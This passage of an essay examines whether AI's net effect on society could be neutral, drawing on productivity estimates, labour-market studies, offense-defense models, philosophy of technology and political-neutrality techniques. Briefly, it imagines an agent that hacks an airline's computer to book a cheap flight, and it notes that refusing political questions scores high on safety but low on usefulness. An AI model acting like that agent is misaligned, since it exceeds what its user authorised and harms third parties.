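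Kokotajlo's side continued the argument in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with slow diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why some people expect fast diffusion. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because firms had to reorganise around them, but a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt to the firm, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment. A company doesn't reorganise itself before hiring an accountant, and it might not need to for an AI system that could learn the job as a new accountant does.

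This reply is good on reorganisation inside a firm but weaker on regulatory approval, liability and infrastructure, which the same survey lists among the reasons to expect delay however capable AI is. A fast effect is therefore most plausible for work that people already do on a computer and no regulator has to approve, such as writing software, and least plausible in medicine and construction.

### Acemoglu's calculation

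Narayanan and Kapoor give no single figure for the size of the effect. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, does. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, estimates how much AI will add to American productivity over ten years. He measures total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. By a version of a result called Hulten's theorem, the gain depends on two numbers:

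productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that AI can profitably help with tasks that account for about 4.6% of the economy, and that it will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. The gain over the decade is therefore 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%. If an economy spends $100, $4.60 of it pays for these tasks, and saving 14.4% of that frees 66 cents. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by somewhat more, about 1%, and calls the effect "nontrivial, but modest". Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% rise in global GDP over a similar period.

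The result is only as good as the two inputs, and both describe AI as it looked when he wrote.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28 points |
| 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.56 points |
| 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.35 points |

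If AI helps with a fifth of all tasks and saves twice as much on each as Acemoglu assumes, the gain is almost nine times his estimate. Yet even very generous inputs to his formula don't produce explosive growth. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, and AI that saved 28.8% on half of all tasks would add less than another 2 percentage points a year.

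One reason is that the formula is an approximation for small changes. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a fifth of all tasks by 90%. The formula multiplies the two and gives a gain of 18%. If every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the cost of making everything falls from 100 to 82, and the same resources produce about 22% more (100/82). If people instead keep spending a fifth of their money on the cheaper tasks, they get ten times as much of them, and output rises by a factor of 10^0.2, a gain of 58%. So when savings are large, the gain depends heavily on whether people can use more of what AI makes cheap. In the fixed-proportions case, even making those tasks free would raise output by only 25%, because the other four-fifths of the work would cost as much as before.

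A more basic complaint is that the calculation covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but sets aside the most important ones, above all faster research. The post suggests that even a mild change, in which more fields of science come to rely on computing power, could double the growth rate of productivity. After ten years of 4% annual growth, productivity would be about 21% higher than with 2% growth, roughly 30 times the gain Acemoglu estimates.

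The formula also leaves out new products. It includes the savings when AI helps a firm write the paperwork for a drug more cheaply, but not the benefit when AI helps find a cure for a previously untreatable disease, because there was no earlier cost to reduce.

Acemoglu's estimate is partly defensible because it covers only ten years. A discovery has to become a product, and firms have to adopt it, before it raises productivity, so faster research in 2027 might add little by 2034. This defence fails over the longer periods needed to judge AI's effect on society. His estimate treats AI much like the light bulb, a labour-saving device that raises output per hour once. Growth returns to its old rate when everyone has one. A general-purpose technology also prompts further inventions, so it can keep raising the growth rate.

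### Rival estimates

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects later estimates that use similar reasoning with different numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel start from a study of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software, and vary the speed of adoption and the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief account for sectors that use little AI, which hold down average productivity growth as other things get cheaper and these sectors take up a growing share of spending. A later study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looks at the economies most exposed to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) re-estimates Acemoglu's two factors from newer studies of tasks and of businesses that had adopted AI.

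| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth per year | Approximate gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity and GDP | about 0.15 points | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | Total factor productivity | 0.25–0.6 points | 2.5–6% |
| OECD | Labour productivity, highly exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 points | 4–14% |
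| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.5–1.3 points | 5–14% |

The highest of these figures is about 20 times the lowest, though the measures differ slightly. All of them imply an effect between hardly noticeable and comparable to a good decade for the economy. Aghion and Bunel add that the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Penn Wharton's projection follows a similar pattern, with a gain that reaches only 3.7% by 2075.

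Models in which AI can replace human labour almost everywhere produce much larger estimates. The economist Anton Korinek describes an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while workers' wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. If companies develop AI of that kind, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not. Korinek, Erdil and Besiroglu are mostly asking what would follow if AI could do nearly all tasks, while Acemoglu asks what AI that helps with some of them will do in ten years.

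Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with good track records to predict the American economy, first without a set scenario and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance on average, yet the median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5%, against about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Even assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5%. Disagreement about the long run came more from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views of how soon it would exist.

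That finding suggests that economists, like Narayanan and Kapoor, separate AI's ability from its effect, but it doesn't show that they are right. The economists cite adoption delays, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the record of earlier technologies, but the rapid scenario goes well beyond anything in that record. Their forecasts under that scenario also vary widely.

Growth of 3.5% is moderate, but it can still come with a large gross effect on society. Over 20 years it makes an economy about 21% larger than growth of 2.5% would. In the same scenario, experts expect the share of adults who have a job or want one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the drop, or around 10 million jobs. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth.

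### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of harm in the employment data is among young workers. Karger and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen compared American workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers. The effects on older workers and on less exposed fields were limited.

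A relative decline in employment can be larger than the share of jobs lost. If employment falls from 100 to 94 in the exposed group and grows from 100 to 108 in the comparison group, the exposed group has declined by 13% relative to the comparison group (94/108 = 0.87) but has lost only 6% of its jobs. Some of a relative decline can be hiring that never took place. Wages in the exposed occupations rose, which is more consistent with firms keeping fewer but more experienced staff than with firms replacing everyone with AI.

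Danish records cast doubt on whether AI is the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment in Denmark in 2025, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, the fall should be steepest at the firms that use it. A general drop in demand could produce the same pattern in both countries without AI. But the comparison isn't conclusive. It could miss a real effect if employees use a chatbot that their firm never officially adopted, or if a firm without AI stops hiring because it is losing business to a competitor that has it.

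Broader measures of the labor market have changed less. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the share of US workers in occupations at each level of exposure to AI was roughly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Karger and colleagues conclude that AI may already be affecting some groups in ways researchers can't yet distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

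Radiology shows that a forecast based only on AI's abilities can be very wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections in which the profession keeps growing for decades, and he says nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still beat AI. He suspects that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, better inputs won't fix the task-by-task method behind Acemoglu's estimate, because automating most of a radiologist's tasks would save much less than the radiologist's salary.

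Workers' own reports are a poor substitute for these records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a METR finding that how much people think AI helps them can differ from the measured gain, so surveys in which employees praise AI tools are weak evidence of higher output.

### What a near-zero average can show

An average effect close to zero in the mid-2020s is weak evidence for small-effect neutrality, because people had not spent years using a finished technology heavily. They used AI for a small part of their working hours, and a single year's change in the business cycle could hide a gain as small as Narayanan's estimate of under 0.9%. Both Acemoglu and AI 2027 would have predicted a result near zero at that point, so finding one does little to favour either.

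Averages also hide effects on small groups. Suppose young workers in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce. If their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by about a quarter of one percent, and by less if firms hire more experienced people instead. The national figure would look neutral even though some young people couldn't find a first job.

Early data are even harder to interpret if the effect is growing. An effect on output that started at 0.1% in the first year and doubled every year would stay below 1% for four years and reach 3.2% in the sixth. A study with a margin of error of one percentage point would not detect it in those first four years, so the results would look the same as those for a technology that was never going to matter. Research on jobs also takes a year or more to conduct and publish, while the leading companies release new models every few months, so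 most published results describe systems that their makers have already replaced.

None of this justifies dismissing every disappointing result by pointing to the next model, since that argument can never be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor run a similar risk when they say that no new breakthrough in ability should make readers doubt their view. But their view does imply predictions about use. If they are right, the share of working time that involves AI should rise slowly, and output should respond only after firms reorganise. If AI systems can solve the problems of their own deployment, output should rise soon after a firm adopts them, and the delay should shrink with each generation of models. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities using records that follow the same firms through several generations of models, but not using national averages.

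Growth figures leave out much of what people care about. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A chatbot that replaces a friend adds almost nothing to GDP, whether the user is better or worse off for it. Output can also rise without anyone benefiting. Narayanan and Kapoor note that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains often feed an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but the court is no closer to a just decision.

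## The case that benefits and harms can offset each other

The lawyers' arms race is a small example of offsetting neutrality, because each side's extra documents cancel the other's advantage. Supporters of this idea think much of AI's effect could work the same way. They accept that AI will affect almost everything, but they don't think either the benefits or the harms must outweigh the other. Some scholars have judged farming similarly.

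The case that large benefits and large harms can offset each other is stronger when something links them. Competition, conflict and the way people adapt to new harms can all do this. If the benefits and harms had unrelated causes, nothing would keep them equal, and a small change in either would make the overall effect positive or negative.

### Competition for fixed prizes

Suppose fifty people apply for one job. If AI improves all fifty applications equally, each applicant still has a one-in-fifty chance. The gains cancel out however good the tool is, because there is still only one job. Anyone who stops using the tool falls behind, so everyone keeps using it even though the group gains nothing.

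Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover letter tool on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them. The average job in their data drew about 51 bids. The site launched the tool in April 2023, only for workers on certain paid plans. It writes a cover letter from the job description in one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers scored how closely each letter matched the job post, then compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so they had to assume its effect had settled by the time the tool launched.

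Using the tool raised a letter's score by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most. Access to it seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) from about 7.4% to 7.8%, but this result did not hold in the researchers' robustness checks.

Employers soon trusted good letters less. The link between a closely matched letter and a callback fell by 52%, and it weakened even for letters that workers had written without the tool. Employers instead gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores. Cui and colleagues found no discernible change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

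Those totals don't show who got the jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined how employers had used the letters when hiring for coding jobs on the same site. Before AI writing tools were common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring a letter took effort, and in the paper's model that effort is easier for more able workers, so a good letter was evidence of ability. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. Once AI removes the effort, anyone can produce a tailored letter, and employers can no longer use it to judge ability.

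Galdin and Silbert estimated their model on data from before these tools spread, then simulated the same market with uninformative letters and everything else unchanged. In their results, "surplus" means what people gain from a deal beyond what they give up for it.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
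| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | less than +1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Employers end up with less able workers but pay them less, so they are about as well off as before. Workers save the time they used to spend writing, but this doesn't make up for lower wages and fewer jobs. The net loss of 1% is small compared with the changes in who gets hired. Able workers who also have high costs do worst, with 24% fewer hires, because they can't compete on price and can no longer show how able they are.

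The simulated fall in wages doesn't contradict the stable wages that Cui and colleagues observed. The simulation removes the signal completely, but the site's tool wrote only about 17% of letters in the months they studied, and employers could still check reputations. The simulated fall in hiring, from 40.9% of posted jobs to 40.2%, would be hard to see in a chart of market totals. Cui and colleagues call their findings on welfare preliminary, and warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have no reviews to rely on.

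Other studies suggest that the result depends on the setting. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that better letters brought no more interviews, in this case because AI mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make strong and weak candidates harder or easier to tell apart, depending on the conditions. If the strongest candidates got the most out of AI, their applications could stand out more than before.

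Competition cancels gains only to the extent that the prize is fixed. Two companies racing to develop a drug may compete for one patent, but patients get the drug sooner. Galdin and Silbert make a similar distinction between writing to persuade and writing to inform. An employer who uses AI to describe a job more clearly can help the right people find it, and this need not leave anyone worse off. Such offsetting is therefore plausible in hiring, litigation and advertising, but much less so in medicine or science.

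### Attack and defence

A program that finds flaws in software will find them for whoever runs it, so AI can help both the people who break into computers and the people who protect them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more into a conflict. One of their models concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each searching at random. As long as neither finds more than *N*:

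expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 100 flaws and two equally good searchers, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

So equal improvement helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If AI took both sides from finding 10 flaws to finding 90, the system would end up as exposed as it began, but it would be much more exposed in between. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. Defenders would do better if both sides used similar AI tools and so tended to find the same flaws, and worse if programmers introduced new flaws faster than defenders could find them.

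Events in 2026 suggest that defenders of some software may be approaching the favourable end of the table. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla, the browser's developer, as saying that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively". He agrees, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. In *More Mythos and Mozilla*, Stiennon reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 31 in a release a year earlier. Defenders are finding far more flaws, but these figures don't measure how many remain. The evidence would be stronger if an equally capable model searched Firefox again and found very little.

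According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a follow-up to an assessment of the same Anthropic model, using AI to find software flaws will eventually favour defence, but 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because fixes reach users slowly. It also judges that attackers have the advantage in turning flaws into working attacks.

Firefox has a skilled security team and years of earlier protective work, but many organisations have neither. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that defenders invest. If the attacker in the example finds 50 flaws while the defender still finds 10, the attacker has 45 zero-days instead of 25. AI could therefore make browser users safer and patients at a hospital with old software less safe, and an average of the two effects would describe neither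 group.

Counting zero-days also leaves out how much harm each attack does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the phrase "offense-defense balance" for several outcomes, including the extent of damage and the difficulty of an attack. Attacks could become rarer while the total damage grew.

In some conflicts the defender never catches up. Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern holds only if the defender can cover every route of attack, and they doubt that is possible against missiles. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through when ten missiles face ten interceptors, and ten get through when 100 face 100. Biology may be more like missile defense than browser security. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that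 still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Attackers and defenders spend money even when they are evenly matched. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because keeping the peace then requires expensive armies and any war is large. If AI left the number of successful attacks unchanged but made both sides spend more, society would be poorer by the extra amount they spent.

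### Adaptation by law and habit

People also act to reduce harms once they notice them. Licences, speed limits and seat belts made driving a given distance much safer than in the early years of the car. Employers on Freelancer.com adapted to AI-written letters within a month, without any new law. Habits can change that quickly when the person who suffers from a problem can also fix it. Laws usually take longer, partly because regulators move more slowly than AI developers.

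If society adapted until the harms disappeared and the benefits stayed, the net effect would be good, not neutral. Benefits and harms can keep offsetting each other only if new harms arrive as old ones fade. Suppose AI adds 10 units of harm each year and society removes 20% of the existing harm each year. Harm would settle at 50 units, where the 20% removed each year equals the 10 units added. With a steady benefit of 50 units, the net effect would then stay at zero for as long as these rates and the benefit stayed the same.

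This balance depends on how fast the technology changes. If AI began to add 20 units of harm a year and society still removed only 20% of the total each year, the harm would climb to 100 units. Benefits might also double, so that the two balanced again at twice their earlier levels, but they might not.

Adaptation can also use up some of the benefits. A school that replaces coursework with supervised exams to stop AI-written essays gives up whatever its pupils learned from the coursework. People can learn from a harm only if they survive it and can still change what they do, so adaptation offers little protection against a first catastrophe.

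### How likely cancellation is

Where nothing ties benefits to harms, they could still cancel by chance. Suppose AI affects *n* domains, and its net effect in each is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between any two domains, which is 0 if their effects are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Then:

variance of the net effect = *n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

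The standard deviation of the net effect is the square root of this. For 20 domains, it is about 4.5 if *r* is 0 and 14.5 if *r* is 0.5. If the effects follow a normal distribution, each has an average size of about 0.8, ignoring sign, so the expected gross effect is about 16. The net effect counts as "near zero" here if it is within 1.6 of zero, a tenth of the expected gross effect. The chance of this is about 28% when *r* is 0 and 9% when *r* is 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* for AI.

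The same calculation gives the chance of a near-zero result for other numbers of domains:

| Domains | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 58% | 19% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 20% | 9% |

In the column for *r* = 0, as in the earlier coin-toss example, the net effect gets smaller relative to the gross effect as reach widens. But it still tends to grow in absolute terms. Its standard deviation rises from 4.5 with 20 independent domains to about 32 with 1,000, so society could end up much better or worse off even though most of the effects had cancelled.

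A correlation of only 0.1 removes most of the advantage of having many domains. One likely source of correlation is concentrated control. A few companies running the AI systems in hospitals, schools and courts would be enough, even without the single all-powerful actor of the dominance doctrine. *Not Just Good vs. Evil* (Tidmore, Sabherwal and Grover, 2024) describes a view, which its proponents call balanced, that places AI's effects on a "knife's edge", where economic choices, regulation and other factors could tip them either way. This view does not predict that benefits and harms will cancel out. Regulation that affected many sectors would tip them together, so the view fits a high correlation better than a neutral result.

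Competition for a fixed prize has the opposite effect, because one person's gain is another's loss, which makes the correlation negative. The formula also works if each "domain" is one applicant for a job. When *r* is −1/(*n* − 1), which is only about −0.05 for 20 applicants, the variance is zero, so the effects always cancel exactly rather than by chance.

The calculation also assumes that good and bad effects are equally likely, which supporters and critics of AI would both dispute. If the average effect in each of 20 independent domains were +0.5 instead of 0, the chance of a near-zero result would fall from 28% to about 3%. An average of -0.5 would reduce it just as much. Anyone who expects AI's effects to cancel by chance needs a reason to think the average effect is close to zero.

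One domain can also outweigh all the others. Suppose 19 of the 20 independent domains still have a standard deviation of 1, but the last, which might be engineered pandemics, has a standard deviation of 50. The variance of the net effect is then 2,500 + 19 = 2,519. More than 99% of it comes from that one domain, so the net effect hardly depends on whether the other 19 cancel out.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss in the historical record. Suppose 19 domains each gained 0.5 for certain, for a total of 9.5. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 in a twentieth would lower the expected value by 10, to −0.5. Yet there would be a 99% chance that the disaster didn't happen, and people looking back would then see only benefits.

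### Whether one person's gain can cancel another's loss

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued against adding up effects on different people, objecting that utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by total welfare, does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache gets both the pain and the benefit. If the benefit goes to someone else, it does not make up for the pain in anyone's life. Likewise, when an able freelancer loses work and a less able one finds some, the second freelancer's gain does not make the first any better off.

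Welfare economists can partly reply with the compensation tests that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Kaldor's test counts a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If the winners gain $120 and the losers lose $90, a payment of $90 leaves the losers where they started and the winners $30 better off. The test avoids comparing one person's happiness with another's because each person puts a price on their own gain or loss.

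If the gains and losses are both $90, the winners could compensate the losers in full but would have none of their gains left. The effect is neutral for each person only if the winners actually pay. Otherwise, the losers are still $90 worse off, even though the winners could have compensated them. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, total surplus falls, so the winners gain less than the losers lose and could not fully compensate them.

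The tests have weaknesses even in principle. They treat a dollar as equally important to everyone, although losing $1,000 takes 5% of the money of someone who has $20,000 and 0.5% of the money of someone who has $200,000. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass Kaldor's test and that reversing it can then pass too, because the change can alter what people are able and willing to pay. Money also can't make up for some losses. A government could tax the people who gain from AI and support those who lose their jobs, which would bring the effect closer to neutral for each of them, but it could not compensate people whom AI had helped to kill.

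## Whether an AI system can be neutral by nature or by design

Large benefits and harms rarely stay equal unless something links them, so some people look for neutrality in the technology itself. They may regard AI as a mere tool, or try to design systems that change society as little as possible. A developer can also claim to make no difference because a rival would release the same system anyway.

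### Whether a tool can carry values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended value-neutrality in a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He takes a value to be an endorsement of some state of affairs that moves people to act, and bricks and steel don't endorse anything. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller, 2021) reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows. If artifacts contained values in more than a trivial sense, people could find those values by examining the artifacts. Nobody can, so artifacts contain values only trivially or not at all.

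Pitt's best-known target is Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses made the overpasses above Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt objects that nobody can see the racism in the blueprint, which shows the height of the bridge just as it shows the depth of the roadbed. The consequences might not reveal the value either. If the low bridges had led manufacturers to sell lower, cheaper buses, the same people could have reached the beaches. Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements, for example when they decide how much safety to give up for a cheaper ceiling. He thinks this shows only that human decisions involve values, which nobody doubts.

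Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to see. Bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice their purpose. Under the test he proposes, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. A bridge height that only made sense as a way to stop buses would pass this test, while the depth of a roadbed fails because ordinary engineering explains it. Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, but in 2023 the philosopher Heyndels pointed out that a counterexample to neutrality need not be a real case, so an imaginary planner with the same scheme would be enough.

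Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artifacts outlast the decisions behind them. The bridges Moses built stayed the same height while American attitudes to race changed enormously.

Pitt could still say that the racism was in Moses and that the bridge is a durable obstacle. Both sides would then agree about what the bridge does but disagree about whether the value lies in the bridge or in Moses. Miller thinks the choice matters in practice, because engineers who believe their work is neutral leave the moral questions to its users. His example is Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who later admitted exploiting technicians' blind devotion to their tasks. Pitt, by contrast, worries that people who blame the machine will excuse themselves.

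### What a neutral tool does to unequal users

The historian Melvin Kranzberg wrote in 1986 that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral", now known as his first law. *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018) quotes his explanation that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purposes and can have quite different results in different circumstances. Schatzberg considers this little more than a reminder about unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim that technology is full of human values, both good and evil, because it is a form of human action.

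Pitt could accept Kranzberg's own explanation, since a tool without values can still have large and uneven effects. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders apply Kranzberg's law to AI and conclude that AI's effect depends on choices people make now. On this view the effect could be good or bad, but there is no reason to expect it to be close to zero.

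Toyama (2011) argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that a mere tool can push society in a particular direction because information technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do. Suppose one person can produce 10 units of something useful and another can produce 2. If a tool triples the output of both, they produce 30 and 6, and the gap between them grows from 8 to 24 even though the tool treats them identically. If the first person can also afford a better version that multiplies output by five, the gap is 44.

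Toyama expects such gaps to widen for three reasons: richer people have better access to technology, more skill and useful contacts, and often different motives for using it. He cites Mark Warschauer's research, which found that computers could improve teaching in well-run schools but had no effect or a bad one in schools that struggled with the basics.

A tool that amplifies people's efforts also amplifies harmful ones. If well-meaning people produce 60 units of benefit and hostile people produce 50 units of harm, tripling both raises the net result from +10 to +30. If the harm were 70 units instead, tripling both would lower the net result from −10 to −30. A pure amplifier has a neutral effect only if the good and bad efforts already cancel out, which is very unlikely.

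Toyama was writing about telecentres, television and mobile phones, and his theory fits generative AI less well. He asks readers to imagine a researcher and a poor farmer who each have a day to raise money for charity using an internet-connected computer. The researcher raises more because of education, contacts and confidence. An AI system could write the farmer's appeal but could not give the farmer wealthy contacts. On Freelancer.com, the cover letter tool improved the letters of the weakest writers most. So AI can narrow a gap in skill while leaving gaps in money, contacts and motive, and which gap matters most depends on the activity.

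### Dispositions that a developer chooses

Unlike a hammer, a language model has tendencies before anyone uses it, because its developer has trained it to answer some requests, refuse others and adopt a certain tone.

If meeting Pitt's challenge means pointing to where a value is located, it is even harder to meet with a model than with a bridge. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can pick out one of them as honesty. But anyone with access can measure how the model behaves by asking it the same question a thousand times and counting the answers. Miller's test also gives a fairly clear result. When a developer trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, the training changes the model's numbers, and the developer makes that change only to produce the refusals.

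Miller adds that design documents are evidence of the values in an artifact, even though the values aren't in the documents. AI companies publish some of their design documents, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI's "Model Spec", which describe how each company wants its models to behave. These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but only tests can show whether the training worked.

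Pitt's slogan depends on a person choosing each use of the tool. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher observes that guns may not kill people themselves, but autonomous weapons can. Software agents can also act in ways that no person chose. If a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's computer to do it, the user didn't choose the break-in, and the developer may not have chosen it either.

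Miller's argument from durability is weaker for AI models than for bridges, because a developer can retrain or replace a model within months. The argument may apply better to the procedures that organisations build around a model. Miller notes that in 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. Organisations keep such systems partly because the people who understood them have left.

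### Political neutrality by degrees

A developer who accepts that models have dispositions might still try to build one with no political leaning. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can do this completely. A moderate view is a political position, so moving a model's answers to the centre doesn't make them neutral. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even holding neutrality as an ideal means endorsing particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

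They also give technical reasons. Both the text a model learns from and the people who rate its answers have biases. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

John Rawls distinguished political neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies this distinction to AI. Suppose a chatbot gives every citizen the same accurate instructions for registering to vote. Its developer treats everyone alike and favours no party, but the effect is not neutral, because the party whose supporters were least likely to be registered gains the most votes.

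Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They judge each technique by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control. The last column of the table lists the qualities on which they mark each one down.

| Technique | What happens | Falls short on |
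|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels the bias in its answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever is asking | User control |
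| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Some of these techniques conflict. Uniform neutrality gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives them different ones. Each technique can also fail to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues describe a model that is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and avoids the question by stating the current share. Some users may take that as an endorsement. A model that refuses questions about only one party is biased even though no single refusal expresses an opinion.

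Fisher and colleagues also tested language models. According to *Embracing Contradiction*, refusal scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness, while presenting several views did well on fairness but risked giving users too much to read. A developer can therefore make a model less partisan by accepting drawbacks like these, but can't promise that it will have no political effect.

### Systems designed to change little

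Even an AI system with no political leaning could transform medicine or put millions of people out of work. Research on "low-impact" AI instead pursues small-effect neutrality, in which a system does its task and otherwise leaves the world alone. This would also limit the damage that Russell warned can come from variables an incomplete goal leaves out.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, express this as a formula for what the system should maximise:

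*U* = *u* − *μR*

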